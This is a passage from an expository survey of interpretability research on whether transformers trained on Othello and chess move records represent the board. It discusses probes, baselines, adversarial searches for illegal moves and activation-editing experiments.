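General-purpose models also seem to encode chess positions in their activations, though less exactly. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, tested Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 3.1 without further training. Modenbach gave the models the moves of a game and used 737 linear probes to predict yes-or-no facts about the position from their activations, such as whether the player to move had a knight on f3. Modenbach selected positions to balance the two answers, so that always predicting "no" would be right only about half the time. The median probe was right 96.6% of the time for Qwen and 88.7% for Mistral, and the weakest scored 82.5% and 76.0%. Each position involves many such facts, so these error rates would produce several mistakes in most positions.

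### What the move list gives away

A sceptic can accept all these accuracies and still deny that they show much about the networks, because the board can be worked out from the moves, and the activations retain the moves at least in part. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the objection that the non-linear probe in the first Othello-GPT study may have computed the board itself.

One safeguard is to measure the probe's own power. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The experimenter gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe on them, and computes

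selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that can learn random labels could have learned to compute the real ones itself, rather than decoding a board that the network already represents. This is less likely with a linear probe, which can only compute linear functions of the activations.

Low power is no protection against easy questions, however. Part of the Othello board is obvious from the record, and a probe can score well by picking up only that part. Garg's remedy is to work out how far a predictor could get from simple facts about the moves, without the network. This level is the floor F. The ceiling C is the best possible score given the whole input. It is exactly 1 for Othello, because the moves determine the board. The difference C − F is the headroom, and a probe with accuracy A recovers the share

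U = (A − F) / (C − F)

Garg states the formula for the share of variance explained and uses accuracy in its place when the labels are categories.

For Othello, Garg trained predictors on three baselines and compared them with probes on Othello-GPT for the same positions. The most detailed baseline records which squares have discs, which player placed each one, and how long ago, but it ignores flips. For the moves "c4 c3", it would show the disc on d4 as white throughout, missing that Black had held it for a turn. The room for improvement over this baseline comes from flips.

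| Source of the prediction | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 46% | 46% |
| Move number and location of the square | 62% | 62% |
| The same, plus the last four moves | 66% | 66% |
| Board without flips | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Non-linear probe | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The linear probe for black and white scores 0.745, which is below the floor. Its share of the headroom is −0.30, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. With the mine/yours labels, the linear probe scores 0.986 and recovers 92% of the headroom. The network must have done most of the computation for flipping discs, since neither the bare record nor a weighted sum could easily produce that accuracy.

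The no-flip board is also a stricter comparison than an untrained network, from which the probes of Li and colleagues got about 74% of squares right. Their non-linear probe's 98.3% accuracy on the trained network would close about nine-tenths of the gap between the no-flip board's accuracy and 100%, assuming that the no-flip board is about as accurate on their games as on Garg's. Garg's non-linear probe closed only 45% of the gap on the black/white labels, probably because it had only about 4,700 training positions per square. A baseline that predicted flips by rough rules, without simulating them, would be more accurate than the no-flip board, so Garg's probes would close a smaller share of the remaining gap.

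Chess has no direct counterpart to the no-flip board, and the right floor depends on the notation. With UCI, a reader who knows the starting position and moves each piece from its start square to its end square will have almost the whole board right, apart from castled rooks, pawns taken en passant and promotions. This needs hardly any knowledge of how pieces move. In standard notation, "Nf3" shows where a knight has arrived but usually not where it came from, so the reader has to work out which knight could get there. Karvonen's networks had to do this, which makes their 99.6% more impressive than the same figure would be for a network that reads UCI. But "Nf3" also shows directly that there is a knight on f3, which remains true until the knight moves or is captured. Modenbach's balanced positions don't remove this clue, and without a floor it is unclear how much of the accuracy for Qwen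 and Mistral depends on it.

### Illegal moves from a decodable board

Even when a probe beats its baseline, the network may not use the board that the probe decodes. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer Othello network that made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe decoded the board from this network about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where accuracy was 90.8%. When they edited the activations to change the decoded board, the deeper networks' moves changed to match, but the one-layer network's moves did not.

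The same gap appears when models break the rules. Either an outdated board or a neglected rule could explain the illegal bishop move f8d6 in the earlier example. A probe seems to offer a way to tell which, because one can check whether the move would be legal on the decoded board. Balogh and Jelasity did this for their chess networks, using an opponent that picked legal moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. For the network trained on 16 million human games to predict the next token, 81% of the resulting illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. For those moves, either the network had the information and did not apply it, or it chose the move from another representation that the probe did not capture.

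The labels that experimenters choose also limit what probes can detect. The 13 labels per square in Karvonen's study cover the pieces but not castling rights or whether an en passant capture is possible. A network could represent all 64 squares correctly and still castle illegally. Experimenters could train a separate probe for castling rights, but the accuracy of the board probes doesn't indicate what it would find.

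A correctly decoded board also does not show how the network computed it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a unit in Othello-GPT that responds when a player has just moved to a4 and there are discs on b4 and c4. It pushes the representation towards a board on which b4, c4 and d4 all belong to the player who moved. The real rule also requires that, before the move, b4 and c4 belonged to the opponent and d4 to the player who moved. The shortcut will often give the right answer, and other units may correct it when it does not, but probing only the finished board cannot distinguish the shortcut from the rule.

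Cao and colleagues therefore looked for the rules themselves in the activations. They trained linear probes that could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no disc, and playing out of turn. A second method, which needed no labels, measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, on the assumption that an illegal move in the game record would disrupt the usual pattern. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this detector scored the illegal move as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on moves that trapped nothing (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%), even though occupied squares are the easiest part of the board to decode.

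## Legal sequences that expose wrong rules

A network can move legally in 99.9% of ordinary positions and still have some rules wrong, because most positions don't test most rules. For example, one chess game might begin e2e4 e7e5, and another e2e4 e7e5 e1e2 b8c6 e2e1 c6b8, in which White's king and Black's knight move out and back. Both games reach the same board with White to move and the same legal moves, but in the second White can never castle because the king has moved.

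The shortest continuation that shows this difference has five moves, for example g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 g8f6 e1g1. The first four moves are legal in both games, but the final castling move is legal only in the first game. A network that ignored whether the king had moved would pass any test of the next move in these two positions. It would also rarely make errors in human games, because few players move the king out and back and then clear the path for castling.

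### A wrong model that passes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a game in which this weakness is extreme. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, as in Connect Four, but each column holds n discs and play continues until the grid is full. The only illegal move is choosing a full column, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

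Now take a program that ignores the moves and always gives each column a probability of one in seven. It has no information about the grid. A column can hold anything from 0 to n discs, which makes (n + 1)⁷ states, and in n⁷ of them no column is full and every answer is legal. With 1,000 rows, the share of such states is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

The score would be 34% with the six rows of the ordinary game. The program lacks the rule in both cases, and the score differs only because the rule matters more often on the smaller grid.

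Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the rules completely if it accepts exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence. Testing next moves is less reliable when the network is only almost right. The Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that any two different states have some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that continuation can be long. For one pair of grids in the seven-column game, the shortest has four moves and some have 30, so a test of single moves misses all of them.

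Walker and Lyons avoid the problem by grading the whole state, using networks trained to output it. Vafa and colleagues instead compare longer continuations, which requires a network's output probabilities but not its activations.

### Comparing two histories

Their method first needs a definition of what a network permits. A continuation x₁…xₖ counts as permitted after a history s if the network gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε:

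M(xⱼ | s x₁…xⱼ₋₁) > ε for every j from 1 to k

They set ε at 0.01.

The first test, *sequence compression*, compares two different histories that lead to the same state. A network with the right rules should permit the same continuations after both. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two games had reached. They sampled 30 complete continuations that the network permitted after the first history, then checked whether it also permitted them after the second. The pair fails if the network gives any token in any of the 30 continuations a probability below the threshold.

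The second test, *sequence distinction*, takes two histories of equal length that lead to different boards. Some continuations are legal from the first board but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the network also permits after the first history but not after the second. Precision is the share of continuations permitted by the network after only the first history that are in fact legal from only the first board.

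Both tests depend on looking several moves ahead. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. It scored 100% on the compression test when they compared only the next step, but 50% when they compared full continuations.

They then applied the tests to the random-game and championship versions of Othello-GPT.

| Network | Same board: precision | Different boards: precision | Different boards: recall |
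|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network's score of 0.00 probably makes its representation of the board look worse than it is. Championship players avoid bad moves, so the network gives many legal moves a probability near or below 1%. If a poor but legal move gets 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other, the test records a failure, even though the network may represent the same, correct board in both cases. With 30 continuations that each run to the end of the game, at least one such failure is very likely. The network trained on random games is much less likely to fail this way because its training data favour no legal move over another, so legal moves usually get far more than 1%. Balogh and Jelasity also object to the threshold, which they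 call ad hoc.

Another experiment needs no threshold. The network plays out a game, but at each move there is a fixed chance that the experimenter replaces its choice with a random legal move, called a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal to the end. About 45% of 60-move games contain a detour at that rate, so the network went wrong in roughly three of every four games that had one. With a 10% chance, only 5% of its games stayed legal. For the network trained on random games, 97 to 99% of games stayed legal at every detour rate, up to 50%.

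Without detours, all of the championship network's games were legal. This may be weak evidence that it learned the rules, because a network that always plays its top choice from the same starting point repeats the same game. Still, the drop in legal games with detours suggests that the network depends on familiar positions. The detour results and the sequence tests also point to the same network as having learned the rules better.

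### Learning a new task from a few examples

In a follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned to play also relies on the board when it learns a new task. Every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. If a network organises Othello games by their boards, it should also use the board to generalise from new examples.

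To test this, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled game histories. They then looked at its predictions for other histories, and repeated the procedure with 100 different sets of labels. All the histories came from 210 openings that played the same ten squares in different orders, so the network could not do well just by recording which squares had been played. Two scores measure whether histories with the same board get the same prediction, and whether histories with different boards get predictions that differ across the repetitions. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is how a model with no information would score.

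Learning to play Othello did not raise the transformer's score on either measure. It scored 0.703 on the first, compared with 0.708 for a copy not trained on any games, and 0.624 on the second, compared with 0.843. In four other network designs, training raised the first score and lowered the second. The paper gives the share of these networks' top choices that were legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, so most were legal by either figure.

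Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Two Othello boards can differ in several discs and still allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict moves does less to make it distinguish them. Two results support this. All the networks treated different boards more alike when the boards had the same legal moves. And when the researchers trained a Mamba network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one.

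These results are less damaging to the probing studies than they may seem. Even at 99.6% accuracy per square, many decoded boards may contain a mistake. The random labels also treat two boards that differ by one disc as no more related than any other two. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar boards the same label, which would lower its second score even if it never confused the boards. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more similar in other ways too, so the same problem affects the comparison between boards that share legal moves and boards that don't. Still, a network that had the board available and tended to use it should have done better than an untrained one at giving identical boards the same label, and the transformer did not.

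### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity search directly for legal chess games that lead a network to break the rules, without using thresholds or new tasks. They trained 24 GPT-2-style networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training objectives.

Three of the sets contain random legal games, numbering 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The other three are 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting both sides.

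The first training objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second uses all the legal moves as the target instead of the one move played. The network learns to spread its probability evenly over every square that holds a movable piece and then, given a start square, over that piece's legal destinations. This gives the network direct information about which moves are illegal. The remaining two objectives add a board probe trained jointly with the network, which made almost no difference to soundness.

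In each test, the attacker plays White and the network plays Black, always making the move it ranks highest. Each game begins with ten moves from the network's training data, and Balogh and Jelasity test 1,000 such openings. White plays only legal moves, so a sound network would never make an illegal move in reply.

The most effective attacker, which they call the Illegal Move Oracle, looks one move ahead. Let s be the moves so far, a a legal move for White and b a reply by Black. White plays

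a* = argmax over a ∈ W(s) of [ max over b ∉ W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

For each of its legal moves, the attacker adds the move to the record and finds the illegal reply to which the network assigns the highest probability. It then plays the move for which that probability is highest. The attacker does not try to win, and it needs access to the network's output probabilities.

This attack succeeded in 97.2% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, although that network moves legally 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games. The attack succeeded in about 38.5% of games against the network trained on human games with the same objective.

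"Success" covers more than illegal moves. The networks can also output a token that marks the end of the game, which counts as a failure if the game is not over. Of the 97.2%, illegal moves account for 44.5 percentage points and false endings for 50.2. Every random training game ended by the rules, in checkmate or a draw, so a false ending from this network is a mistake about the position. False endings are harder to interpret in networks trained on human games. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, mostly by resignation or agreed draw, so a network that predicts an early end may be imitating people correctly.

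The table shows results for ordinary next-token prediction. Every column after the first gives the share of games in which the network failed, counting false endings as failures. The last column is for a variant of the attack that sums the probabilities of all candidate illegal replies instead of taking the largest.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Network plays both sides | Random opponent | Summed look-ahead attack |
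|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 61.6% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 56.3% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 26.3% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 76.2% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million engine | 99.77% | 31.6% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 42.7% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

More training data helped throughout. The look-ahead attack beats all three networks trained on random games almost every time, so its success rate barely shows the improvement, but the games last longer with more data. They average 21 moves after the opening for the smallest random set and 52 for the largest. The networks trained on 10 million random games and on 16 million human games make legal moves at almost the same rate in ordinary games, but their failure rates against a random opponent differ by a factor of six.

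Balogh and Jelasity also attacked the networks by playing the least likely legal moves, an extreme version of the detours from the Othello study. This was usually about as effective as playing random moves, so a game full of strange moves is a weaker test than one deliberately steered towards an error. Another 24 networks, built on the newer LLaMA design, were at least as vulnerable to the look-ahead attack, so the failures are probably not specific to GPT-2.

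### Human-game networks in unfamiliar positions

The network trained on human games looks much sounder than the others in the table. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was only because it imitates competent players and so makes sensible moves, which lead to positions like those in its training data. So they replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones.

The success rate of the look-ahead attack rose from about 38.5% to 66.7% after 20 random opening moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. The success rate of a random opponent, which uses no information about the network, also rose, from 10.7% to 24.4%, 36.0% and 49.5%. After 60 opening moves, only 90 moves remain before a game becomes longer than those in the training data, so game length may explain part of the last increase, but it can hardly explain the first.

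The rules of chess are the same after a random opening, so a network that had learned them in general form would not be affected like this. At least some of the tested network's legal moves depend on patterns in human play that a random opening destroys.

The chess numbers do not quite support the Othello finding that random games teach the rules better, although this result seems to fit it. Even after 60 random moves, the human-game network failed less often than the network trained on 10 million random games did from its own training openings, both against the look-ahead attack (86.4% against 97.2%) and against a random opponent (49.5% against 67.3%). The comparison is not clean, because the human-game network had somewhat more data and probably beats a weak opponent sooner, which leaves less time for mistakes. The two studies also use different measures, since the Othello sequence tests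 penalise a network for giving too little probability to legal moves, whereas the chess attacks only count failures in its top choice. A network trained on strong games can do badly on the Othello measure and well on the chess one, because it puts most of its probability on a few good moves and too little on legal bad ones.

### Games longer than the training games

For human games, training on all the legal moves raised ordinary legality from 99.85% to 99.98%, but puzzlingly, the failure rate against a random opponent rose from 10.7% to 91.4%.

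The length of the games explains most of this. A network trained to treat all legal moves alike plays aimlessly, so its games against a random opponent are long, averaging 132 moves after the ten-move opening. The network trained on next-token prediction averaged 50, presumably because it checkmates a random opponent quickly. Many of the networks break down once a game passes 150 moves. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 15.1 points of the 91.4% to illegal moves and 1.6 to false endings. They don't explain the rest, but it probably consists of failures past move 150.

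Training on all the legal moves seems to teach networks the rules better than ordinary next-token prediction does. Under the look-ahead attack, networks trained on 10 million random games lasted 81 moves on average with the first objective and 52 with the second. A success rate that ignores how long games last would suggest the opposite.

Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as evidence that the networks do not use an abstract board that is independent of the game's length. Another, more mundane explanation is that the GPT-2 design learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and no training game went past about the 300th token, so beyond that point the network receives inputs it was never trained on. This alone could make a network with an accurate board at move 149 lose it by move 151. The LLaMA networks partly support this explanation, since their design encodes the distance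 between tokens instead, and some of them play legally past move 150. But they also show a strong bias towards the training length, and most of their errors occur before it.

Either way the network is unsound, since a legal game may continue past move 150. But the collapse is poor evidence that the network has misunderstood how the pieces move.

### Does a worst case matter?

A natural reply is that nobody plays like the look-ahead attacker, which uses the network's probabilities to search for a mistake, and that almost any trained network has some input that one can find to make it fail. On this view, a network that moves legally 99.86% of the time has learned chess for practical purposes, and the exceptions reflect the search method more than what the network learned.

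The reply is right about frequency. Attack success is the share of games in which the network makes an illegal move, not the share of its moves that are illegal, and each game stops at the first failure. When the network trained on 10 million random games was attacked, games lasted 52 moves on average. The network made half of those moves, so it failed about once in 26 of its own moves. In ordinary test games, it makes an illegal move about once in 700 moves. For someone who only wants the network to continue games like those in its training data, the second figure is the relevant one.

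The milder tests in the table don't all show broken rules either. When White played the legal moves that the human-game network ranked highest, illegal moves accounted for only 3.0 percentage points of the 28.7% failure rate. False endings accounted for 21.2 points, and many of those may be plausible resignations. Against a random opponent, the network made an illegal move in 4.9% of games.

But one counterexample refutes the claim that the network has learned the rules, however the attacker found it. The failures also don't depend on a clever search. The human-game network failed in half of its games when they began with sixty random moves and the opponent then played at random. The look-ahead attack from ordinary openings succeeded more often, in 65.4% of games, when the network sampled from its four most probable tokens instead of taking the top one. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a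 sign that the attack finds whole regions of play where the network is unreliable, not just isolated errors.

A low success rate does not show that a network is sound, because a better attacker might succeed more often. Adding up the probabilities of the illegal replies, instead of taking the largest, raised the success rate against the human-game network from about 38.5% to 48.1%, and both versions of the attack look only one move ahead.

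### When the network is given the board

The attacks don't show whether a network has learned the wrong rules or represents the board incorrectly, and random play may make the position harder to track.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters that receives each position in FEN and outputs a move, so it does not have to track the board through a sequence of moves. They trained it on about 525 million positions labelled with Stockfish's best move, after removing every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested it on the removed positions and on more unusual boards.

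| Positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions and puzzles | 100% |
| Puzzles of the kinds removed from training | 99.6% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.45% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
| Two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% |

A network that had only memorised typical positions could not do this well on boards with a dozen knights. This one must have learned something general about how the pieces move, which suggests that many failures in the attacks may come from losing track of the position more than from not knowing the rules. The comparison is indirect, because this network is three times as large as Balogh and Jelasity's, it learned from far more carefully labelled data, and nobody searched for positions that would defeat it.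 Its error rate of 3 to 4% is also high for shuffled starting positions, where almost all the legal moves are simple pawn and knight moves.

Mészáros and colleagues found four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzle positions. In all four, the network moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king. It handled the other 338 positions with a pinned piece correctly. The input contained the whole board, so a missed update from an earlier move cannot explain the errors. The network either misread the position or failed to apply the rule about pins.

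## Whether the decoded board determines the move

A network that has the whole board in its input can still move a pinned piece. Similarly, a network that reads only moves may not use the board to choose its move, even if a probe can decode an accurate board from its activations. To test whether the move depends on the board, researchers edit the network's internal representation of the board and check whether the move changes accordingly.

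### Editing one square

Take an Othello game in which Black has opened with c4. Black now has discs on c4, d4, e4 and d5, White has one on e5, and White can play c3, c5 or e3. The experimenter leaves this record alone and changes the network's board:

1. Choose a square and a new label for it. Here d4 changes from "yours" to "mine", as if it held a white disc.
2. Take the probe's direction w for that label and add it to the activations h that the network computes after the last move: h′ = h + γw. The number γ sets the strength of the edit.
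3. Let the rest of the network run on the edited activations, usually repeating the edit at several layers.
4. Work out the legal moves on the edited board and compare them with the network's new predictions.

With a white disc on d4, c3 would become illegal because it would no longer trap a disc. The moves b4, d6 and f4 would become legal, and c5 and e3 would stay legal. A network that uses the decoded board should therefore stop predicting c3 and start predicting the three new moves, while one that does not use it should still predict c3. The network cannot get the answer from memorised games, because the first move always flips a disc and so this board never occurs in legal play.

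Li and colleagues introduced this test for Othello-GPT. Their non-linear probe has no fixed direction for each label, so they changed the activations in small steps instead:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

Here L measures how far the decoded board is from the edited one, and α is the step size. Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that, with the mine/yours labels, adding w once works just as well.

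Both teams had to edit several layers, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and draws on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers.

### How closely the moves follow the edit

To score an edit, Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They counted the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it. Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of count, while Karvonen measured the share of chess moves that were legal on the edited board.

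| Study and edit | Measure | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, boards that legal play can reach | Errors per board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: the same, boards that legal play cannot reach | Errors per board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's owner | Errors per board | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | Errors per board | 2.73 | 0.02 |
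| Karvonen: remove a piece, 8-layer network | Legal moves | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| Karvonen: remove a piece, 16-layer network | Legal moves | 40.5% | 92.0% |

Li and colleagues count each mistake twice, because every wrong move in the list takes the place of a right one. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the model listed the legal moves perfectly for at least 94% of the edited boards, and for at least 97% of the boards that legal play cannot reach.

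The chess test is somewhat easier to pass. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five new moves. Subtracting the direction for "my pawn on c2" might only make the network less likely to move that pawn, without changing a representation of the board. Most other moves would still be legal, so the score would rise anyway.

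Karvonen's figures show that this is not the whole explanation. With the edit, 90.4% of the smaller network's moves were legal on the edited board, but only 81.8% were legal on the original one. So at least 8.6% were legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen move to the missing pawn's square. Without the edit, that share could not have exceeded 0.2%, because 99.8% of the moves were legal on the original board. The edits were also imprecise. After Karvonen deleted one pawn, the probe decoded the other pawns less clearly, which may explain some of the moves that were still illegal on the edited board.

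In some networks, a probe can decode the board but edits to it do not work. Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer Othello network did not respond to edits, and Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results editing the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games.

### Moves that do not wait for the board

A successful edit shows that the decoded board can affect the move, but the network may also choose moves in other ways. Nanda and colleagues looked for these by comparing the layers at which the board and the legal moves can first be decoded from Othello-GPT. For each position, they found the earliest layer from which their probe decoded all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's output step to every layer, as if it were the last, and found the earliest layer at which the N most probable moves were all legal.

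From about move 30, the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which would not happen if the network always worked out the board first. This became more common as the game went on. It also happened when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

Late in a game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may use a simpler test, such as whether an empty square has certain neighbours. It still uses the board to some extent, since edits after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT either has several mechanisms for finding legal moves or computes a rough answer in early layers and refines it with the board in later ones.

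Edits can also show which squares matter for a particular move. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top choice fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned to pick good moves as well as legal ones.

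### Two sets of rules in one network

All these networks learned a single game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on two games at once, with 20 million random games of each. Nothing in a game record says which game it comes from. One of the games was usually ordinary Othello, and the other was one of these variants:

- *NoMidFlip* has the same starting position and the same test for a legal move, but only the discs at the two ends of a trapped row flip. If the row has three discs, the middle one keeps its colour.
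- *DelFlank* starts with the discs spread out. A player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear.
- *Iago* is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

A network that handles two games mostly seems to share one board representation between them, rather than keep a separate board for each. Chawla and colleagues trained a probe for each game and compared the directions that stand for the same fact, such as "the disc on c3 is mine", using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and later layers. For DelFlank it was only about 0.67.

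Chawla and colleagues then swapped the probes, editing the board of one game with the directions from the other game's probe. The predicted moves followed these edits almost as well as they followed edits made with the game's own probe, even for DelFlank. But the researchers edited all eight layers at once, and they warn that this may be stronger than necessary. Such a strong edit could hide smaller differences between the two games' boards.

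The scrambled game separates the board from the symbols used to record it. The similarity between the directions for ordinary Othello and those for Iago was about 0.03, no higher than for random vectors. Chawla and colleagues then looked for the rotation that brought one set closest to the other. A rotation leaves lengths and angles unchanged, so it can line up the two sets only if the vectors within each are arranged the same way. Rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, but it also raised the similarity of random vectors to 0.68. The 0.98 is therefore less striking than it sounds, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to line up 192 vectors.

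Chawla and colleagues also ran a more convincing test. They fitted one rotation to the activations from all layers, fed the network new games in the ordinary notation, and applied the rotation at a single layer. The network then predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly, whichever of the first seven layers they chose. Without the rotation, it scored −2.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct probabilities and 0 is no better than guessing uniformly.

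Many sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, with different legal moves. A network with a shared representation of the two games has to weigh both possibilities, and Chawla and colleagues traced how it does so. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, a set of units called neurons that process the vector at each position in the sequence separately. The fourth layer's feed-forward block compares the two games, producing a signal that is strong on squares where their boards differ and close to zero elsewhere. One attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal to that layer's feed-forward block.

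Chawla and colleagues tested this circuit on sequences that were legal in both games, measuring the probability on moves legal in only one of them. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello had 48% of this probability before any edit. Pushing the circuit one way raised their share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1%. Pushing a different head in the same layer had no effect. Switching the circuit off raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. The total on legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, so an ordinary measure of legality would hardly show the damage.

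In a simpler version of the experiment, the researchers added a direction representing "this is NoMidFlip" at the fifth layer. The predicted moves shifted towards that game, but the NoMidFlip board decoded from later layers barely changed, even on squares where the games' boards differ. The decoded board therefore does not determine the move by itself. The model could make an illegal move by applying the wrong game's rules to a correct board.

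The network handled DelFlank differently, treating longer sequences that were legal in both games as ordinary Othello. Random DelFlank games soon stop being legal Othello, and Chawla and colleagues estimate that only about 19 games out of the 20 million in training were still legal in both at move 10. A probe in the fifth layer decoded about 99% of the Othello board correctly but only 67% of the DelFlank board. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank changed the network's moves and raised the probe's accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

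### Evidence that chess networks ignore the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity reach almost the opposite conclusion about their chess networks, arguing that in most of them the decoded board has no causal role in predicting the next token.

If a network chose its moves from the decoded board, it should make many illegal moves against the opponent described earlier, which plays legal moves that make this board as wrong as possible. This opponent did lower the accuracy of the decoded boards, but the networks failed less often against it than against an opponent that moved at random. The network trained on 10 million random games failed in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% against random moves. The network trained on human games failed in about 6%, compared with 10.7%.

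These totals understate the attack's effect, at least on the random-game network. They include false endings and failures in very long games, and games against the opponent that corrupted the board were much shorter than those against the random opponent, averaging 44 moves instead of 107. The network made an illegal move about once in every 160 of its own moves when the opponent corrupted the board and about once in every 570 when the opponent moved at random, so illegal moves were more than three times as frequent under the attack.

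But the corrupted board may not have caused the illegal moves. The network made them almost as often, about once in 190 moves, when its opponent played the moves to which the network gave the lowest probability. The probe and the network probably both do worse in unfamiliar positions.

Balogh and Jelasity then checked how many of the forced illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, as most should be if a wrong board caused them. The share ranged from 2 to 19% in the networks trained on the three largest sets of games, and from 11 to 58% in the others.

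In the paper's table caption, these percentages are the share of illegal moves that are legal on the decoded board, but in the main text they are the share that are "also illegal" there. The caption must be right, because some of the probes labelled almost every square correctly in ordinary games, and a move that is illegal on the real board is also illegal on a correctly decoded one. With those probes, nearly all the illegal moves should be illegal on the decoded board, so 2 to 5% has to be the share that are legal. The caption also fits Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion that the decoded board is closer to the truth than the network's move.

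In the networks trained on the three largest sets of games, a wrong decoded board can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the forced errors. The percentages for human games are based on few cases, because in 1,000 games the attack produced only about 60 failures in the ordinary network and fewer than 50 in the one trained jointly with a probe.

Joint training is further evidence for Balogh and Jelasity's view, because it made the correct board easier to decode without making the network use it. The accuracy of the decoded board rose from 97.0% of squares to nearly 100% for human games, but soundness barely changed.

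Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients. One gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the error in the next token, and the other does the same for the decoded board. If both predictions relied on the same information, one might expect the two directions to be related. They measured the cosine distance between them, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so vectors at right angles have a distance of 1. The averages for the 24 networks ranged from 0.966 to 1.000.

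### What the last layer cannot show

All these probes read the last layer. The network computes its prediction directly from that layer's vector, so no later layer could apply the rules to the board. If a network used its board in the middle layers, the last layer's vector would already contain the result, and changing the board in that vector would be too late to affect the prediction.

Karvonen's experiments can test this explanation because they include edits to one layer at a time. The table gives the share of the 8-layer network's moves that were legal on the edited board. Without an edit to the network, the share was 41.0%.

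| Edited layer | Legal on the edited board | Change from no edit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| Second | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| Third | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| Fourth | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| Fifth | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| Sixth | 77.2% | +36.2 |
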